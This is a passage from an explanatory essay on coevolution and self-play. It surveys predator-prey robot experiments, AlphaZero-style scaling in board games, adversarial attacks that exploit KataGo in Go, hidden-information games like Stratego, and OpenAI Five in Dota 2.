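A population that always moves to whatever beats its current members can also get steadily worse. From (4, 4), the same two moves lead through (5, 2) to (3, 3), and eight moves are enough to get from (5, 5) to (1, 1). Each player beats the one before it, so a record of the results would look like uninterrupted improvement. The decline is visible in this game because each player is a pair of numbers, but a robot has no such numbers. Watson and Pollack therefore separate a player's perceived performance from its performance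 on an external measure.

The move from (5, 5) to (6, 3) is also a small case of over-focusing, where a population adapts to one weakness of its current opponents and loses abilities it doesn't need against them. The mutant gained a point in the first number, which mattered against its current opponent, but lost two in the second, so it loses to (4, 4), which its parent would have beaten. Over-focusing can also happen without a ring. For example, a predator that meets only slow prey can lose its speed even if speed would help against every other kind of prey.

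Disengagement happens when one side always wins. If the predators in the one-number game have the numbers 3, 5 and 7 and the prey have 20, 21 and 22, every predator loses every contest, so the 7 leaves no more offspring than the 3. Among the prey, the 20 wins as often as the 22. Selection has stopped acting on either population, and if most mutations are harmful, both can get worse for a long time without any change in the scores. Bader-Natal and Pollack, in *A Population-Differential Method of Monitoring Success and Failure in Coevolution*, produced disengagement in a numbers game with a ring in it. Another run, with the same type of algorithm and game, locked into failure in a different way, so the rules alone don't determine how a race will break down.

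Sims's species that never found an effective response may have been in this position, and so are the newts whose poison no longer harms the local snakes. Experimenters often have to intervene to prevent disengagement. Simione and Nolfi's main experiment limited the predators' top wheel speed to 85% of the prey's to keep either side's average score from reaching the maximum or minimum. Sutskever expected rivals to set the right level of difficulty for one another, but here the researchers set it, at least at first.

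In 1998, Sevan Ficici and Jordan Pollack described another failure, the mediocre stable state. Two populations settle into a pattern where neither gains from small changes, although both are far from good. For example, prey might hug the walls of an arena while predators patrol them. A prey that strays slightly gets caught, and a predator that strays slightly catches less. A predator that knew how to corner its prey might beat them all, but no series of small improvements leads to that skill. This differs from a Nash equilibrium, where neither side would gain even from a completely new strategy.

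As in self-play, scores can stay flat during training whether the agents are succeeding or failing in these ways. With two populations, even a rising score may only mean that the opponents have got worse.

### Keeping old opponents

In 1997 Christopher Rosin and Richard Belew proposed the "hall of fame", an early form of population training. The best individual from every generation is archived, and new agents compete against these past winners as well as their contemporaries.

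In Nolfi and Floreano's experiments, the hall of fame produced historical progress without global progress. According to Simione and Nolfi, robots that evolved against the whole archive kept getting better at beating the opponents in it, but they were less effective than robots that coevolved without an archive. Simione and Nolfi think this happened because the growing number of old opponents makes a population settle early on a mediocre solution, and because the robots overfit to the few really different opponents in the archive. The newest champion's share of the test also shrinks as the archive grows. If every member counts equally, that share falls from a tenth after ten generations to a thousandth after a thousand, so there is less and less reward for countering a new strategy.

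Training against random opponents avoids overfitting because the agents always face new opponents. But random opponents don't get any stronger, so training against them can't teach an agent to beat strong players. In 2013, Spyridon Samothrakis, Simon Lucas and Thomas Runarsson found that, in the board game Othello, training against random opponents did much worse than training against a small archive that admitted a new player only if it beat every player already there. That rule works only where the same two players always produce the same result, which isn't true of most robots.

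### Networks that grow

Another diagnosis is that the agents' networks have no spare capacity for a new skill. In *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011, first published in 2004), Stanley and Miikkulainen argue that a network of fixed size uses all its connections to encode its present strategy, so it can learn to dodge right only by altering the connections that make it dodge left. If evolution can add connections, the network can gain the new skill and keep the old one. In their method, NEAT, networks start with only direct links from sensors to motors, and mutations occasionally add a connection or a node. NEAT also divides the population into species of similar networks that compete mainly among themselves, because a network that has just grown usually needs some generations of tuning before it can compete with the rest of the population.

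The experiment was a robot duel. Each robot loses energy when it moves and gains energy when it eats, and if the two collide, the one with more energy wins. A robot therefore has to decide when to eat, chase or run. Each network fought twelve opponents, including four champions of the strongest rival species and eight drawn at random from a hall of fame.

To measure progress, Stanley and Miikkulainen counted "dominant" strategies. The champion of the first generation counts automatically. A later champion counts only if it beats each earlier dominant strategy over 288 games, with the food in 144 different layouts. Dominant strategies therefore cannot form a ring in which each beats the next and the last beats the first. This method also avoids a flaw in the master tournament, which would rank a strategy that beats 499 of 500 opponents above one that beats 498, even if the second wins when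 the two meet.

Over 13 runs of 500 generations, the dominant networks tripled their connections on average and gained almost six internal nodes. When the experimenters picked winners at random, small networks survived alongside large ones, so growth wasn't automatic. In one run, a robot learned to rest when it was low on energy. A new node later let it switch to an all-out attack when it was ahead, without disturbing the resting behaviour. In another, a robot let its opponent take the second-last piece of food and saved its energy for the last piece, which was closer to it. By the time they met, it had more energy than its opponent.

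For comparison, Stanley and Miikkulainen ran the same contest with networks of fixed size and with large networks that could only shrink. They scored each run's best strategy by the highest-ranked strategies it could beat on the growing networks' lists of dominant strategies.

| Networks | Score | Generation at which growing networks were as good | Dominant strategies per run | Last one appeared (generation) |
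|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growing | 91.4% | 343 | 15.2 | 354 |
| Fixed, 5 internal nodes | 80.3% | 159 | 13.0 | 291 |
| Fixed, 10 internal nodes | 40.4% | 24 | 12.0 | 172 |
| Fixed, with the structure of the best growing network | 82.4% | 193 | 14.0 | 302 |
| Shrinking | 57.3% | 56 | 23.2 | 444 |

Giving evolution the best structure from the start didn't close the gap, so the advantage came partly from the order in which the networks acquired their parts. Counting victories can be a misleading way to measure progress. The shrinking networks produced by far the longest series of dominant strategies, each better than all its predecessors, but the improvements were so small that these networks ended up only at the level the growing networks had reached after 56 generations.

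Stanley and Miikkulainen write that a network that can always add new dimensions can keep making progress "indefinitely long". In the 500-generation runs with growing networks, however, the last dominant strategy appeared at generation 354 on average, so a typical run produced nothing better for well over a hundred generations before it ended. The networks had clearly improved before then, with 15 dominant strategies. If the champions' strength had varied at random with no trend, there would have been about seven, and the last would have appeared around generation 250 on average. With steady improvement to the end, the last would have appeared close to generation 500. Longer runs might have produced more, but each of these took five to ten days on the computers of the time.

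### 150,000 generations

Simione and Nolfi continued their runs 300 times as long. They simulated a predator and a prey in a walled arena three metres square, each with a network that had ten internal neurons and 442 adjustable numbers. A chase lasted up to 100 seconds, and the predator's score depended on how soon it touched the prey. Robots that had recently used a lot of energy slowed down, so running at full speed all the time wasn't an advantage.

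Their "generalist" algorithm follows the machine learning practice of testing a model on data it hasn't trained on. Two populations of 80 robots take turns evolving. On each turn, the algorithm picks ten strong opponents that are vulnerable to different robots, and ten robots that do well against them. Those ten robots then evolve against only those ten opponents for 100 generations. In each generation, every robot produces a mutated copy, which replaces its parent if it does at least as well. At the end, the 80 original robots and the ten new ones face all 80 opponents, and the best 80 robots survive.

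The last step removes improvements that work only against the ten training opponents. In the numbers game, a player at (6, 3) would do well in training against (5, 5), but it would then lose to players like (4, 4), and those losses would count. A player higher on both numbers would pass both tests.

As a control, Simione and Nolfi ran ordinary coevolution, in which every robot trained against all 80 opponents and none were held back. These robots showed no significant historical or global progress, so a large pool of current opponents was not enough by itself.

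With the generalist algorithm, predators from generation 150,000 scored about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000, but only about 0.25 against prey of their own time. Prey from generation 150,000 scored about 0.9 against the old predators and 0.75 against the current ones. The predators' score against their contemporaries fell over the run, so judging from the training record alone, they would have seemed to be getting worse. Both predators and prey also did better against opponents from the control runs than against their own contemporaries. Their skills therefore transferred to new opponents, but the arena and the game were still the same.

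To find out how long progress lasted, Simione and Nolfi tested robots from every 10,000th generation against the final generation of opponents. They report global progress up to generation 80,000 for the predators and 120,000 for the prey, but the slowdown looks sharper in their detailed results. Predators from generation 140,000 did significantly better against the final prey than predators from generation 30,000, but not significantly better than those from generation 40,000. For the prey, the corresponding generations were 70,000 and 80,000. With only five runs of each kind, the tests could easily have missed small gains. Simione and Nolfi read their curves as showing consistent progress throughout, but the significance tests don't confirm that improvement continued to the end.

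Simione and Nolfi also measured how complex the robots' behaviour was. At each step they took the change in forward speed, *f*, and in turning speed, *r*, and averaged the two over the *s* steps of a chase:

c = Σ(|f_t − f_(t−1)| + |r_t − r_(t−1)|)/2s.

A robot that circles at constant speed scores zero. If a robot's forward speed goes from 0.5 to 0.5 to 0.9 over two steps and its turning speed goes from 0 to 0.4 to 0.4, the changes add up to 0.8, and c is 0.8/4, or 0.2. Chases in which the predator kept reversing to block the prey's escape routes scored high. Aimless twitching would also raise the score, though, and Simione and Nolfi say the measure suits only simple robots like theirs.

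By this measure, behaviour became more complex until about generation 90,000, while ordinary coevolution produced no increase. Complexity and performance rose together, with correlations of 0.90 for the predators and 0.95 for the prey. Any two quantities that rise over the same period will correlate strongly, so these correlations are weak evidence of cause. An arms race can evidently reward better strategies without rewarding more complicated ones, since the prey went on improving for some 30,000 generations after complexity stopped increasing, and some improvements during the run made behaviour simpler.

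Why the robots' progress slowed is unclear. Their networks couldn't grow, which would limit progress if Stanley and Miikkulainen's argument is right. The arena may also have allowed only a limited number of ways to chase and escape. When Simione and Nolfi added a pillar in the middle that a robot could hide behind, the rate of progress stayed about the same, although earlier studies had suggested that a more complex environment helps. But a single pillar is a small addition, so the experiment doesn't settle whether a much more complex environment would have kept the robots improving.

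In *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics*, Guttenberg and Goldenfeld (2007) report open-ended growth in complexity in a predator-prey model called Foodchain. They first describe an earlier simulation in which each species had features from a fixed list, and the features of predator and prey together determined who ate whom. Interaction between species increased the number of features, but they point out that this growth had to stop because the model couldn't create features that weren't on the list. In Foodchain, mutation works the same way however complex the genome already is. Their result supports the idea that some of the ceilings in simulated evolution come from how researchers represent the organisms. However, greater complexity may not mean greater ability, since Stanley and Miikkulainen's largest fixed networks were among their worst fighters. Only contests between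 later and earlier organisms could show whether the added complexity in Foodchain made them better at hunting or escaping.

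## Board games from backgammon to Go

Board games provide the strongest evidence that self-play can keep rewarding greater ability over a wide range of skill. The rules never change, and a program can play millions of games against itself. Researchers can also test it against human champions in the large games and against programs that play perfectly in some of the small ones. They can therefore measure how much a further increase in ability helps and see where increases stop helping.

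### Backgammon and its dice

In the early 1990s Gerald Tesauro, a researcher at IBM, had a neural network learn backgammon by playing itself. The network estimated the chance of winning from a position, and the program chose the move that led to the best estimate. After each move, a method called temporal-difference learning shifted the previous estimate slightly towards the new one. At the end of the game, it shifted the estimate towards the actual result. If the network estimated a 50% chance of winning and then 60% a move later, it learned to rate the earlier position slightly higher. The network played almost randomly at first but eventually surpassed one that Tesauro had trained on expert games. A later version, TD-Gammon, which also used some features designed by hand, reached the level of the world's best players.

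Temporal-difference learning didn't bring similar breakthroughs in comparable games, so it was unclear why it had worked so well in backgammon. Jordan Pollack, who also worked on the numbers games described above, investigated this with Alan Blair. They took a network with about 4,000 adjustable numbers, all set to zero, and had it play against a slightly mutated copy. If the copy won, they adjusted the original network's numbers, then repeated the contest. This is about the simplest learning method there is, but it produced a competent player. In *Why Did TD-Gammon Work?*, Pollack and Blair (1996) concluded that Tesauro's success owed more to coevolution and to backgammon itself than to his method. Pollack and Blair (1998) added in *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* that the game stops a self-taught player from settling into a mediocre pattern with its own copy.

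Dice are a plausible reason. They lead to positions that neither player would have chosen, so even two identical copies meet many different problems. They also let a weaker player win fairly often, so results stay informative when the players differ in strength. The drawback is that a worse challenger sometimes wins by luck.

Tesauro didn't accept that his method mattered so little. He found that his 1992 networks played much better than Pollack and Blair's against Pubeval, a standard benchmark program. In *Comments on "Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy"* (1998), he suggested that random mutation had found only a linear approximation to good play, which scores a position by adding up the merits of its separate features. Such a player can learn that an exposed piece is bad, but not that it is worse when the opponent has a strong home board. Both sides may be right.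 Backgammon could explain why even a crude learner gets started and doesn't get stuck, while the learning method determines how strong it becomes.

### How AlphaZero learns

Chess and Go have no dice, so they are a harder test of self-play. In 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go entirely from games against itself, and then AlphaZero, which applied nearly the same method to other games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero started from random play and was given only the rules. Within 24 hours it was superhuman at chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go, and beat a world-champion program in each.

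AlphaZero has a neural network that takes a position and outputs a probability for each legal move and an estimate of who will win. Before each move, the program uses the network to guide a search through possible continuations. The search repeatedly walks down the tree of moves, and each walk is called a visit. On each visit, the search favors moves that the network rates as probable or that have led to good results, but it also tries some it has rarely explored. When it reaches a new position, the network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update the averages for all the moves that led there.

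Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. After 300 visits the search has tried A 60 times, B 210 times and C 30 times, because B's continuations turned out better than the network expected. The program then chooses move *a* with probability

π(a) = N(a)^(1/T) / Σ N(b)^(1/T),

where *N* is the number of visits and *T*, the temperature, controls how random the choice is. At *T* = 1, the probabilities are 20%, 70% and 10%. At *T* = 0.5, B's probability rises to 91%, and as *T* approaches zero the program always plays B.

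When the game is over, the network learns from every position in it. Its move probabilities *p* shift towards the search's probabilities π, and its estimate *v* of the result shifts towards the actual result *z*, which is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training reduces

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a),

plus a small penalty for large connection strengths. In the example, the second term is 1.14 with the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.80 if it matched the search exactly. The improved network then guides a better search, which produces better games to learn from.

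A program can learn from an opponent against whom it always scores 50% because each game still has a winner, which shows which positions are worth reaching, and because the search finds better moves than the network would suggest alone. The opponent's strength rises automatically with the program's own, as Sutskever expected. But much of what the program learns comes from looking ahead rather than from outsmarting a rival.

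Without dice, the program also has to create its own variety. Versions of AlphaZero usually mix random noise into the network's suggestions during training and choose early moves at a high temperature. Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, left nearly all of AlphaZero's settings alone but had to adjust how long this randomness lasts separately for each game, because it strongly affected how well their programs learned. Pollack and Blair's point about backgammon seems to apply here too, although the randomness comes from engineers instead of dice.

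### What more computing power buys

In *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, Jones (2021) measured the returns in Hex, a game where two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their own two sides of the board wins. He trained about 200 AlphaZero-style networks on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, saved 2,800 snapshots during training, and had them play about 700 million games. He used a program that plays perfectly on these boards as an independent benchmark.

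Strength followed the same pattern on every board. At first, programs played no better than random even with extra training computation. Then strength rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in training computation, until play was perfect. While strength was rising, a program with twice its opponent's computation won about two games in three.

A simple lottery gives the same odds. If one player draws two random numbers, the other draws one, and the highest number wins, the first player wins two times in three, because each of the three numbers is equally likely to be the highest. Jones suggests that more computation may similarly give a player a larger pool of strategies to pick from, though he says the match could be a coincidence. The lottery also shows how a contest can keep rewarding effort even as the effort achieves less and less. A player with twice as many draws as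 the opponent always wins two times in three, even when both have so many draws that their best numbers hardly differ.

Neumann and Gros found the same kind of relationship in two other games. In Connect Four, players drop pieces into a vertical grid and try to get four in a row. In Pentago, they try to get five in a row, and each turn ends with a player rotating a quarter of the board. They trained more than 2,000 agents altogether, counting saved versions, and found that playing strength is a power law in the size of the network. If program *i* has *N_i* adjustable numbers and program *j* has *N_j*, the expected score of *i* is

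E = 1/(1 + (N_j/N_i)^α),

where α is 0.88 for Connect Four. If *i*'s network is ten times as large, the fraction is 1/10, and a tenth to the power of 0.88 is about 0.13. E is then 1/1.13, or 88%. The same exponent gives the Elo gain, which is 400 × 0.88 × log₁₀(10), or 352 points. Doubling the network is worth 106 points and an expected score of 65%.

The exponents from both studies give the following returns, before the limit of perfect play reduces them. The exponent for Hex comes from converting Jones's 500 points.

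| Game | What increases tenfold | Exponent | Elo gain | Expected score against the smaller program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | Network size | 0.88 | 352 | 88% |
| Pentago | Network size | 0.87 | 348 | 88% |
| Connect Four and Pentago | Training computation | 0.55 | 220 | 78% |
| Hex | Training computation | 1.25 | 500 | 95% |

The rows for network size apply when each network trains long enough to play as well as its size allows, and the rows for computation apply when the designer chooses the best network size for the available computation. Nobody knows why the same increase brings a much larger gain in Hex, though it may have helped that Jones's networks grew in depth as well as width.

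Each doubling of computation adds the same number of Elo points, so nothing in the rising stretch looks like saturation. But each doubling also takes twice as much extra computation as the last, so the return on each added unit diminishes. With an exponent of 0.55, going from one unit of computation to two adds 66 points, while going from 1,000 units to 1,001 adds about a tenth of a point.

A power law in Elo points could also appear if programs were good only at beating programs like themselves. Neumann and Gros checked this in Connect Four with opponents made by weakening a perfect solver by varying amounts. When they recalculated the ratings using only games against these opponents, they got almost the same exponent. So in Connect Four, the measured gains also held against opponents that hadn't learned by self-play.

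### When larger networks play worse

In Oware, an African game in which players capture seeds from a row of pits, the largest networks played worse than medium-sized ones, even though a larger network can represent everything a smaller one can. The networks had not reached perfect play, since the same method with different settings achieved higher ratings.

Neumann and Gros (2024), in *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law*, traced the problem to how often different positions occur. In games between AlphaZero agents, the frequency of the *n*th most common position is roughly proportional to 1/n^α, with α between 0.8 and 1.0. With α = 1, the tenth most common position occurs a tenth as often as the most common one. Word frequencies follow the same pattern, which linguists call Zipf's law. The networks predict common positions better than rare ones, even though the common positions, mostly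 openings, are much harder to analyse.

This works well in Connect Four and Pentago because openings are both common and important. In Oware, however, the board empties as the game goes on, and many games end in one of a fairly small set of nearly empty boards, so these late positions are also common. The largest networks became very good at judging them and worse at judging openings. In the very largest, judgement of openings improved early in training and then got worse, while judgement of endings kept improving. The better judgement of endings doesn't make up for the worse judgement of openings, since even an unguided search can solve a nearly empty board.

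Checkers, where the board also empties, showed the same reversal, but the cause isn't settled. The problem remained when Neumann and Gros left late positions out of the training data. In 2022 they had suspected the format in which the network received Oware positions. They fixed the same problem in another game by restoring a rule from AlphaGo Zero, under which a new version replaces the current one only after beating it in a match. Under either explanation, competition was still available to these programs and still rewarded better play, but their learning failed through a kind of forgetting.

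### Perfect play and draws

The plateaus in Hex and Connect Four are a different kind of limit, set by the rules. On a 9×9 Hex board, Jones's method reached perfect play in under three hours on a single graphics card. In Connect Four, the largest networks came within 10 Elo points of the solver, an expected score of about 49% against it. In Pentago, strength levelled off near that of a benchmark player that could look up perfect opening moves in a four-terabyte database.

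These games are small, and perfect play quickly gets harder to reach as a board grows. Jones found that each time a Hex board grew by one row and one column, perfect play needed seven times as much computation. If that continued from a 9×9 board to a 19×19 one, the size of a normal Go board, perfect play would need about 280 million times as much. Jones tested the pattern only up to 9×9, and Hex isn't Go, so this is only a rough indication of how hard perfect play can be to reach on a larger board.

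Chess seems to be much closer to its ceiling. When AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs, it won 28 and drew 72, a score of 64% and a lead of about 100 Elo points. From the normal starting position, today's best engines draw nearly every game against each other, so organisers of engine championships choose openings that give one side an advantage. If one engine wins two games out of 100 and draws the rest, it scores 51%, a lead of 7 Elo points. It may be much better than its opponent at analysing chess positions, but under the rules of chess that rarely produces a win. Jonathan Schaeffer's group proved in 2007 that perfect play in checkers leads to a draw, but nobody has proved this for chess.

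Go on a 9×9 board may also be close to this point. In 2026, the maintainers of KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, enlarged its public library of analysed 9×9 openings by about 70%. *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that most opening lines considered drawn in the previous edition stayed drawn. Clearly inferior moves became more certain to lose, although the assessments of some other variations changed a lot. More analysis still finds new things about the game, but it rarely changes the result between two players who both know the best lines.

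### A weak player that beats KataGo

AlphaZero trained a separate network from scratch for each game, so learning chess did not help it play Go. A less demanding test of generality is whether a Go program plays well against every kind of Go player.

The small games already gave some reason for doubt. Neumann and Gros tested their Connect Four networks, without search, on positions from random games and compared their judgments with a perfect solver's. Larger networks were hardly better than smaller ones at predicting the winner from these positions. They were much better on positions from their own games, so the added size had mostly helped them learn about positions that good players reach.

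Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, looked for similar gaps in KataGo, which learns by a much more efficient version of the AlphaZero method. Their attacker also used a network and a tree search, but it played all its training games against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play as the attacker would. The attacker had no access to the network's weights.

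Wang and colleagues kept the opponents matched by hand. They started the attacker against an early version of KataGo that didn't search, so that the attacker had some chance of winning. Whenever it won often enough, they moved it on to a stronger version or let KataGo search more.

The first attacker exploited the rules by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the official scoring for computer Go favoured the attacker. It won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, and its training used 0.13% as much computation as KataGo's. Wang and colleagues then forbade KataGo to pass while passing could still change the result, and this attacker lost all 1,000 games that followed.

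A new attacker, trained against the repaired KataGo, found a weakness in the program's skill at Go itself. The attacker lures KataGo into building a large group of stones in a ring, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until the move before. KataGo lost 97.3% of 1,000 games with 4,096 visits per move, which makes it far stronger than any human. With ten million visits, which can take over an hour per move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

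Exploitability cannot be calculated exactly for a game as large as Go, but any successful attack gives a minimum value. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, an attack that wins 97.3% of games against one of the strongest Go players in the world gains an average of about 0.95 per game. By this measure, that player is almost as exploitable as someone who always plays rock in rock-paper-scissors, against whom an opponent can gain 1 per game.

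The attacker is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs. It trained only against KataGo and learned little beyond how to exploit one mistake that KataGo makes. An opponent who sees that the ring is in danger can save it in time, and the rest of the attacker's play is too weak to win. Letting the attacker search beyond 600 visits per move didn't help, so its success doesn't come from looking further ahead.

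People can copy the attack because it depends on a recognisable shape rather than a memorised sequence of moves. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, learned it from the game records and won more than 90% of his online games against a highly ranked KataGo program, without help from a computer. He even won after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would beat practically anyone. Other players have since used the attack against several other leading programs. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other Go programs.

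Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. Czarnecki and colleagues expected such cycles to become rare near the top of a game like Go. Either some cycles still occur at a very high level of play, or KataGo isn't as close to the top as its results against people suggest.

### Attempts to repair it

In December 2022, KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games, 0.08% at first, from positions where the ring attack was already under way. The original attacker soon won none of 50 games against it. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further against the improved KataGo, the attacker used a slightly different ring and won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

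Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, then tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own, after much more training. The second was an arms race in which a defender and an attacker took turns learning to beat each other for nine rounds. The third was a different type of network. KataGo's network is convolutional, so it combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and its developer thought it might have learned a local rule for judging groups that fails on large rings. Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a network that can compare distant parts of the board directly.

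None of the defences stopped the attacks. The table gives results for the ring attack and its variants, including the earlier ones from Wang and colleagues. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the results don't show which defence was strongest.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo May 2023, practice on ring positions | 4,096 | 47% |
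| KataGo December 2023, the same with more practice | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo May 2024, the same with further positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds of the arms race | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

More search helped KataGo to some extent. *Beyond the Board*, an account of the same research, reports that the attacker's win rate against the December 2023 network fell from 65% to 27% when KataGo's search visits rose from 4,096 to 65,536. Another attacker exploited an unrelated weakness in that network and won 91% of games at 512 visits. It got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly, after which a rule against repeating positions kept KataGo from recapturing what it needed.

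The arms race is the most relevant to Sutskever's claim. Each new defender soon beat the attacker it had trained against more than 95% of the time, and it generally beat the earlier attackers as well. New attackers could also beat old defenders. In Simione and Nolfi's terms, both sides made historical progress, as the robots with a hall of fame did. But the final defender was still not good against attackers in general. A fresh attacker that had never played the earlier defenders, with less than 5% as much training as the final defender, won 81% of games against it when the defender searched with 512 visits, and 4% when it searched with 4,096.

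The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked is from May 2024. KataGo has continued to train since then, and a later version may be harder to beat. But resisting known attacks would not be enough to show that the weakness is gone, because the earlier defences withstood known attacks too and then failed against attackers that had time to adapt.

### A gap in self-play or in this recipe?

One interpretation is that self-play inherently leaves such gaps. If neither copy of a program ever threatens a ring, misjudging one never loses a game, and the mistake can persist however much the program improves elsewhere. Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and several other programs have the same weakness, although different teams built them. Tseng and colleagues think the most likely remaining explanation is that playing an equally strong opponent that thinks the same way discourages exploration.

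Another gap like rings is the "flying dagger", a complicated opening pattern that earlier Go programs handled badly. KataGo's developers fixed the problem by adding practice positions by hand. *Adversarial policies in Go*, a collection of the researchers' games, shows a professional playing the flying dagger against the transformer, which had trained without those positions and seemed to have the old weakness.

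The other interpretation is that the weakness comes from AlphaZero's particular method. All the vulnerable programs follow that method closely, so their shared weakness is little evidence about other forms of self-play. In theory, a program that always learned the best response to the average of all its past play would approach a Nash equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game, where no opponent could exploit it. AlphaZero trains mainly against its latest version and has no such guarantee. Both groups of researchers suggest that population training, or methods that aim directly at an equilibrium, might discover the ring attack and teach programs to defend against it.

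The failed defences count against a simple version of either interpretation. The arms race supplied the opponents that self-play had lacked, but the defender still treated each new ring as a new problem. To a human, the differences between these rings are subtle and hardly change how to defend. This suggests that the networks learn the concept badly even from many examples, which may be a problem with deep learning more than with competition. But nine rounds may have been too few. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them, and Tseng and colleagues think that a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a program safe.

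To help settle the matter, researchers could train a strong Go program with a population or equilibrium method, then give an attacker the same access and computing budget it had against KataGo.

### What hidden information changes

Equilibrium methods matter more in games where players can't see everything. Chess and Go always have a best move that a player can safely announce in advance. In Stratego, each player secretly arranges an army and tries to capture the opponent's flag, so being predictable is a weakness. Suppose there were only two places to hide the flag, and the opponent had time to attack one of them. A player who always chose the same place would lose to anyone who noticed. The only safe strategy is to choose at random, with equal probability for each place.

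Hidden pieces also make AlphaZero's search difficult to apply. A Go position has a definite value under perfect play, but the value of a Stratego position depends on what each player believes about the other's pieces, and therefore on how often each player bluffs. Stratego also has too many possible arrangements of pieces for the search methods available in 2022 to handle. Its game tree is about 10^175 times as large as Go's.

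DeepNash, a Stratego program from DeepMind, therefore did not use search. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes how it used self-play to look for an approximate Nash equilibrium. Training slightly penalizes each player for departing from a reference strategy, which makes the two learners settle on a strategy instead of cycling through different ones. That strategy becomes the new reference, and the process repeats. In the two-corner example, a player who started by choosing left 80% of the time would drift towards 50% and stay there. DeepNash ranked third among the expert players on the Gravon games platform, and according to *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) it won nearly every match against other Stratego programs.

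Self-play later exceeded that level despite the hidden information. In 2025 Samuel Sokota and colleagues reported a Stratego program that played much better than the best humans. It combined self-play with a form of search suited to hidden pieces, and cost only a few thousand dollars to train.

Another recent result suggests that programs don't always need special equilibrium methods to play games with hidden information well. Generals.io is an online war game on a grid, in which players see only the area around their own territory. In *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026) trained a program by ordinary self-play for seven days on four graphics cards. Its only reward depended on whether it won or lost. The program came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public ladder. It also beat the two strongest human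 players 189–67 and 32–18, leads of about 180 and 100 Elo points.

Straka and colleagues found that the program played better when they averaged its network's connection strengths over recent training instead of using the latest ones. Averaging often helps neural networks for reasons unrelated to competition, but here it may also smooth out some of the circling. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who cycles through the three moves is easy to beat at any moment, but its average play is close to the equilibrium.

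High rankings and wins against champions don't show how close these programs are to an equilibrium. KataGo had an excellent record too, and the Go community had used it for years before anyone trained an opponent specifically to beat it.

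## StarCraft II and Dota 2

AlphaZero and KataGo search many moves ahead before they play. That is much harder in StarCraft II and Dota 2, two video games with professional leagues, because both sides act at once, several times a second, and see only the parts of the map near their own units. In 2019, programs from OpenAI and DeepMind reached a professional standard in these games without search. OpenAI relied mostly on ordinary self-play, while DeepMind used a league in which most programs were trained only to expose other programs' mistakes.

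### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a building in the enemy base. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI Five, which used five copies of one network to control the five heroes. Each copy chose about 20,000 actions in a 45-minute game.

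The program learned nothing from human games, but its engineers made the task easier. They limited it to 17 of the game's 117 heroes and wrote fixed rules for some decisions, such as which items to buy. They also rewarded it for intermediate successes like gathering resources, because wins alone gave it too little to learn from. They subtracted each team's reward from the other's, which kept the game zero-sum.

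The latest version played itself in 80% of the training games and an older version in the other 20%. The games against older versions were meant to prevent what Berner and colleagues call strategy collapse, where a program loses the ability to handle most opponents because a few tricks are enough to beat its immediate predecessor. Simulated predators and prey had the same problem in the 1990s.

Each older version *i* had a score *q_i*, and its chance *p_i* of being the opponent was proportional to e^(q_i). When the latest version beat it, its score fell by

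0.01/(N p_i),

where *N* is the number of older versions. When the old version won, its score stayed the same. Dividing by *p_i* cancels out how often an opponent comes up, so all opponents that always lose drop at the same average rate, and one that still wins half its games drops half as fast. For example, take two old versions with equal scores in a pool of 1,000, one that always loses and one that wins half the time. After 200,000 games against the pool, the second would come up about 2.7 times as often as the first.

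Training took ten months and 770 petaflop/s-days of computation, or about 7 × 10^22 calculations. OpenAI (2019) estimates that the program played the equivalent of 45,000 years of Dota. In August 2018 it lost both its matches against professionals at The International, the game's world championship. In April 2019 it beat the reigning champions, OG, two games to none.

OpenAI attributes the difference between the 2018 and 2019 versions of its Dota 2 program to eight times as much training. The 2019 version won 99.9% of its games against the 2018 version, a lead of 1,200 Elo points after three doublings of computation. The comparison favours the newer version because the two played on an edition of the game that the older one had never trained on.

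Berner and colleagues also rated OpenAI Five throughout training against a fixed set of reference programs. On their scale, random play scores 0 and a lead of 8.3 points means winning about 80% of games. OpenAI Five ended above 250, which is about 30 such leads above random play. Greater ability continued to win more games across that whole range.

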